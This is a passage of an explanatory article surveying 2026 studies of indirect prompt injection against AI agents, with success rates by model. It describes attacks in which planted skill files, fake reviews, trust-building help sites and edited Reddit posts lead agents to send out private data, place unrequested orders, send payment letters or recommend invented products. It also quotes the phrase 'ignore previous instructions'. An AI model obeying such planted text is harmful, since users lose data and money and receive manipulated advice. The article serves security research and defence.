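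The same two models were much more vulnerable as coding agents. Here the attacker's text was in a skill file, a document of instructions that the agent loads at the start of a session. In the most effective file, a long checklist of ordinary programming steps hid a script that sends out private data. This file worked on Sonnet 4.6 in all 40 trials, though two other attacks failed on Sonnet in all 80 trials. The best attack on GPT-5.4 worked in 79 of 100 trials, but GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to a wider range of attacks, with an average success rate of 67% across six.

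Saban attributes the gap to uneven training, because researchers have studied browser attacks more than attacks through skill files. But a skill file is supposed to contain instructions and a product page isn't, so an agent has more reason to obey the file. The comparison can't separate these two explanations.

### When attempts are cheap

The security firm Gray Swan gave human attackers many more tries in a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

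The competition was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The researchers therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. It was also harder in one way, because an attack usually counted only if it left no trace in the agent's final answer, which Li and colleagues did not require. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate.

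At a success rate of 0.5%, or one in 200, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 139 attempts (1 − 0.995^139 ≈ 0.50) if every attempt had the same independent chance. Real attempts varied more than that. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results and never in the other 24. Successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

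An attacker can also practise on their own copy of an agent, where failures have little consequence and alert nobody, and then publish only the text that worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. That figure matters more than the 0.5% for a user whose agent meets an already tested attack. Some attacks also work widely. One template, which tells the model that it is in a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models.

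Attackers can also automate the revising. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested injections from real websites on seven agents in a sandbox. Unchanged, the injections succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of tasks. The researchers then used language models to analyze each failure and rewrite the injection, for up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79–95% against the other five.

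Many of these successful attacks only changed the agent's answer. Attacks that had to change something else, such as a file or a message, succeeded 8% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 29% of the time against GPT-5.5. Their harms are closer to those of Li and colleagues' web attacks, and the lower success rates suggest that newer models' actions are harder to manipulate than their answers.

Li and colleagues doubted that optimising attacks would work well against commercial agents, partly because an outsider gets no feedback. But an attacker who can run the same agent can see how it responds and use a language model to rewrite the attack. Building a system to do this takes some skill, but using someone else's may not.

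### What the developers report

Developers' own figures are mostly low, but they don't all measure the same thing. Saban quotes Anthropic's results for two versions of Claude Sonnet. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's results for a later model, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's results.

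| Model | Whose test | What it measured | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Browser scenarios, with repeated attempts | 49.36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | Browser scenarios, with repeated attempts | 1.29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, with results in Anthropic's system card | General injection test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
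| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Attempts through web pages, emails, files and other content | 3.77% |

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on how it is measured. In Gray Swan's competition, 1.0% of attempts on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded, while Anthropic's test gave a rate of almost 50%. The two tests used different attacks, but they also counted success differently. The competition divided successes by all attempts, while Anthropic measured success per scenario and allowed the attacker repeated tries.

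The fall in the attack success rate from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 is large enough to suggest a real improvement, and Anthropic says Opus 5 improved on its predecessor in coding, computer use and browser use. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.8%. Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 is nearly immune applies to Anthropic's own software, so an agent that another company builds on the model could be more vulnerable.

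Both companies have released newer models since these tests, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Researchers outside Google have tested its models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But Chen and colleagues' rewritten attacks succeeded on 93% of tasks against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so improvement against old attacks did not carry over to new ones.

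### Fake reviews and helpful websites

Li and colleagues' trials did not show whether the agent obeyed because of Reddit's reputation or because of the post's instruction. Later attacks show that ordinary user posts can still be dangerous, and one experiment measures the effect of trust directly.

*Agent Data Injection* (Choi, July 2026) describes an attack by researchers at Seoul National University that needed only one fake product review. When a user asked Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, to summarise the reviews on a page, the agent instead placed a one-click order for a product the user had not requested. The attack still worked with Claude Opus 4.8. Two other agents, Nanobrowser and Google's Antigravity, also clicked buttons that their users had not intended them to click.

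According to Choi, the agent mistakes the attacker's text for trusted data. Training a model to reject suspicious instructions may not prevent that mistake, which could help explain why this attack worked on a newer model than the ones that resisted Saban's attack. Ottenheimer's allow list for payments wouldn't have helped if the shop was a real one on the list, but asking the user to confirm each purchase would have.

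In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents mock office tasks, such as settling travel expenses, and let them look for help on a malicious website. The site first gave five pieces of correct advice that the agent could check. It then presented a harmful action as the next step, such as sending a payment letter in the finance department's name to an outside address. Averaged across three agents, this "Earn-then-Exploit" attack succeeded in 71.4% of the 56 scenarios, counting a scenario as a success if either of two attempts worked.

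They also varied the amount of help. Against OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded in 25.0% of scenarios with no help and 85.7% with all five pieces. Against ZCode, an agent running the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, the rate rose from 37.5% to 67.9%. This supports Li and colleagues' view that trust matters, although here the trust came from the site's own help rather than from Reddit's reputation.

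The wording of the final request mattered just as much. When the researchers kept the five pieces of help but removed the official-sounding rules from the request, the rate for Codex fell to 12.5%, lower than with no help. Teaching agents only to distrust unfamiliar sites would therefore fail to address much of what made the attack work.

Xu and colleagues also produced some evidence on whether agents would find such a site, which Li and colleagues did not measure. Xu's team put only the genuine help pages on the public web and had ZCode search with Bing. ZCode found the right page in 46 of 56 tasks and followed its advice in 43. But the team had designed each page for one particular task. In the ten tasks where ZCode missed the page, pages with similar titles ranked higher.

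### Checking the action or checking the page

Xu and colleagues' defence checks who authorised an action. The agent refuses any operation on a list of sensitive ones unless it finds that the user or a company rule requested it, the task can't be finished without it, and a permission table allows it. The attack success rate fell to 0% on the two agents they tested, Codex and ZCode, and both completed every task.

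The result is promising, but the test favoured the defence. Every task had a safe alternative, so the agent could always refuse the harmful action and still finish. The researchers also did not adapt the attack to evade the checks. They put the checks in the system prompt, so the model had to apply them itself. Ordinary software that blocked unauthorised actions would be harder to manipulate. A company can write a permission table for its expense system more easily than a shopper can write one for the whole web.

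Another approach is to screen pages before the agent reads them. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector that missed few attacks and wrongly flagged 1.35–7.40% of harmless pages, depending on the page format. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models they tried, wrongly flagged about 14–15%.

Asking the agent's own model to spot attacks is not enough to stop them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection while working on a task, the same model had identified the attack when the researchers asked it separately.

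### Research agents

Li and colleagues measured how often PaperQA retrieved a planted document, but not how often the final answer repeated it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) measured both on a newer kind of research agent, which runs many web searches and writes a report with citations. It tested three open systems on 176 questions about topics such as restaurants, antivirus software and investments. All three used the small model GPT-4o-mini.

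The researchers first found which Reddit threads and other publicly editable pages kept appearing in the agents' searches on a topic. They then edited the search result for one such page, adding about 13 words that recommended an invented product or business. They made this edit inside their test software, so nothing false went onto the live web.

| System | Retrieved the altered page | Mentioned the invented name once it had retrieved the page | Mentioned it across all runs |
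|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

About half or more of the reports omitted the name even after the agent had retrieved the page, so Li and colleagues' 100 retrievals out of 100 don't imply 100 harmful answers. Results also depended on the topic. Agents readily recommended a fake roadside-assistance service but were much less likely to recommend an unknown cryptocurrency.

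The test assumed that the attacker's words would appear in a search engine's short extract, but an attacker doesn't control what the extract includes. When the researchers instead added a longer passage to the end of whole Reddit threads, 18–31% of reports still mentioned the invented name. They did not test how long such a post would survive moderation.

They couldn't test the attack on commercial products without planting false content on the live web, so they measured how often the products cited publicly editable pages. Such pages made up 12.1% of citations by Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those by OpenAI's Deep Research. Gemini therefore seems more exposed, though its citation rate doesn't show whether Gemini would repeat a planted recommendation.

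In the case closest to Li and colleagues' altered recipes, the researchers used 460 questions adapted from forums about medical supplements and got Co-STORM to mention a nonexistent compound in 10% of reports. Blocking publicly editable sites stops the attack but also removes genuine advice from other users. Filters that look for unnatural text did not work because the planted passages read more fluently than real posts.

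### What the browser allows

The harm an injection can do also depends on what the agent can access. Ordinary browsers follow the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data, even when one is embedded in the other. An attacker may be able to use an agent that can read both sites to move data from one to the other.

Researchers at the University of Washington studied seven browsers with built-in agents and found that four created ways around this rule. In an attack they carried out on one of the four, ChatGPT Atlas, a malicious site took information from the site it was embedded in. The other three, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet, had the conditions for similar attacks, but the researchers did not demonstrate any.

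Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. The least risky, Firefox AI Mode, was also the most limited. Li and colleagues had to put a card number and login details into the system prompt, whereas a browser agent may already have access to the user's email and bank account. So even if fewer injections succeed against newer models, each success could do the user more harm.

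The researchers also found that some agents' memories mixed information from different sites. An agent might reject an instruction on a Reddit page but follow it later, once it has lost track of where the instruction came from. OpenAI and Perplexity declined the researchers' report, and Anthropic did not respond. Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed the findings with the researchers.

### Injections on live websites

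Injections now appear on real websites, though most are not attempts at theft. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. With results from two internet scanning services included, the study confirmed 15,387 injections.

Many of these injections came from site owners who wanted to keep AI programs from copying their content, or to make them produce nonsense. Only 1.4% were in comments and other user posts, and just 13 tried to obtain secrets or a system prompt. The researchers searched for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they would probably have missed an ordinary invitation to fill in a form, like the one on Li and colleagues' refrigerator site. Their data may also underrepresent social media, where such a post would probably appear.

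They tested 100 of the injections on 13 models summarising web pages. The highest success rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. These models had no tools, so the test doesn't show how often a full agent would take a harmful action.

Chen and colleagues' collection is better evidence that agents encounter injections in practice, because it came from pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They confirmed injections on 58,036 pages, or 5.3% of those they checked. Software had already flagged all the checked pages as suspicious, so the share among all pages was probably much lower.

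Neither study measured how many users lost money or data, and the agents Chen and colleagues tested rarely followed injections that were used unchanged. But attackers do seem to be trying. After Zhang and colleagues released an early version of their paper, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said people were already posting there to manipulate AI recommendations, and changed how they moderated.
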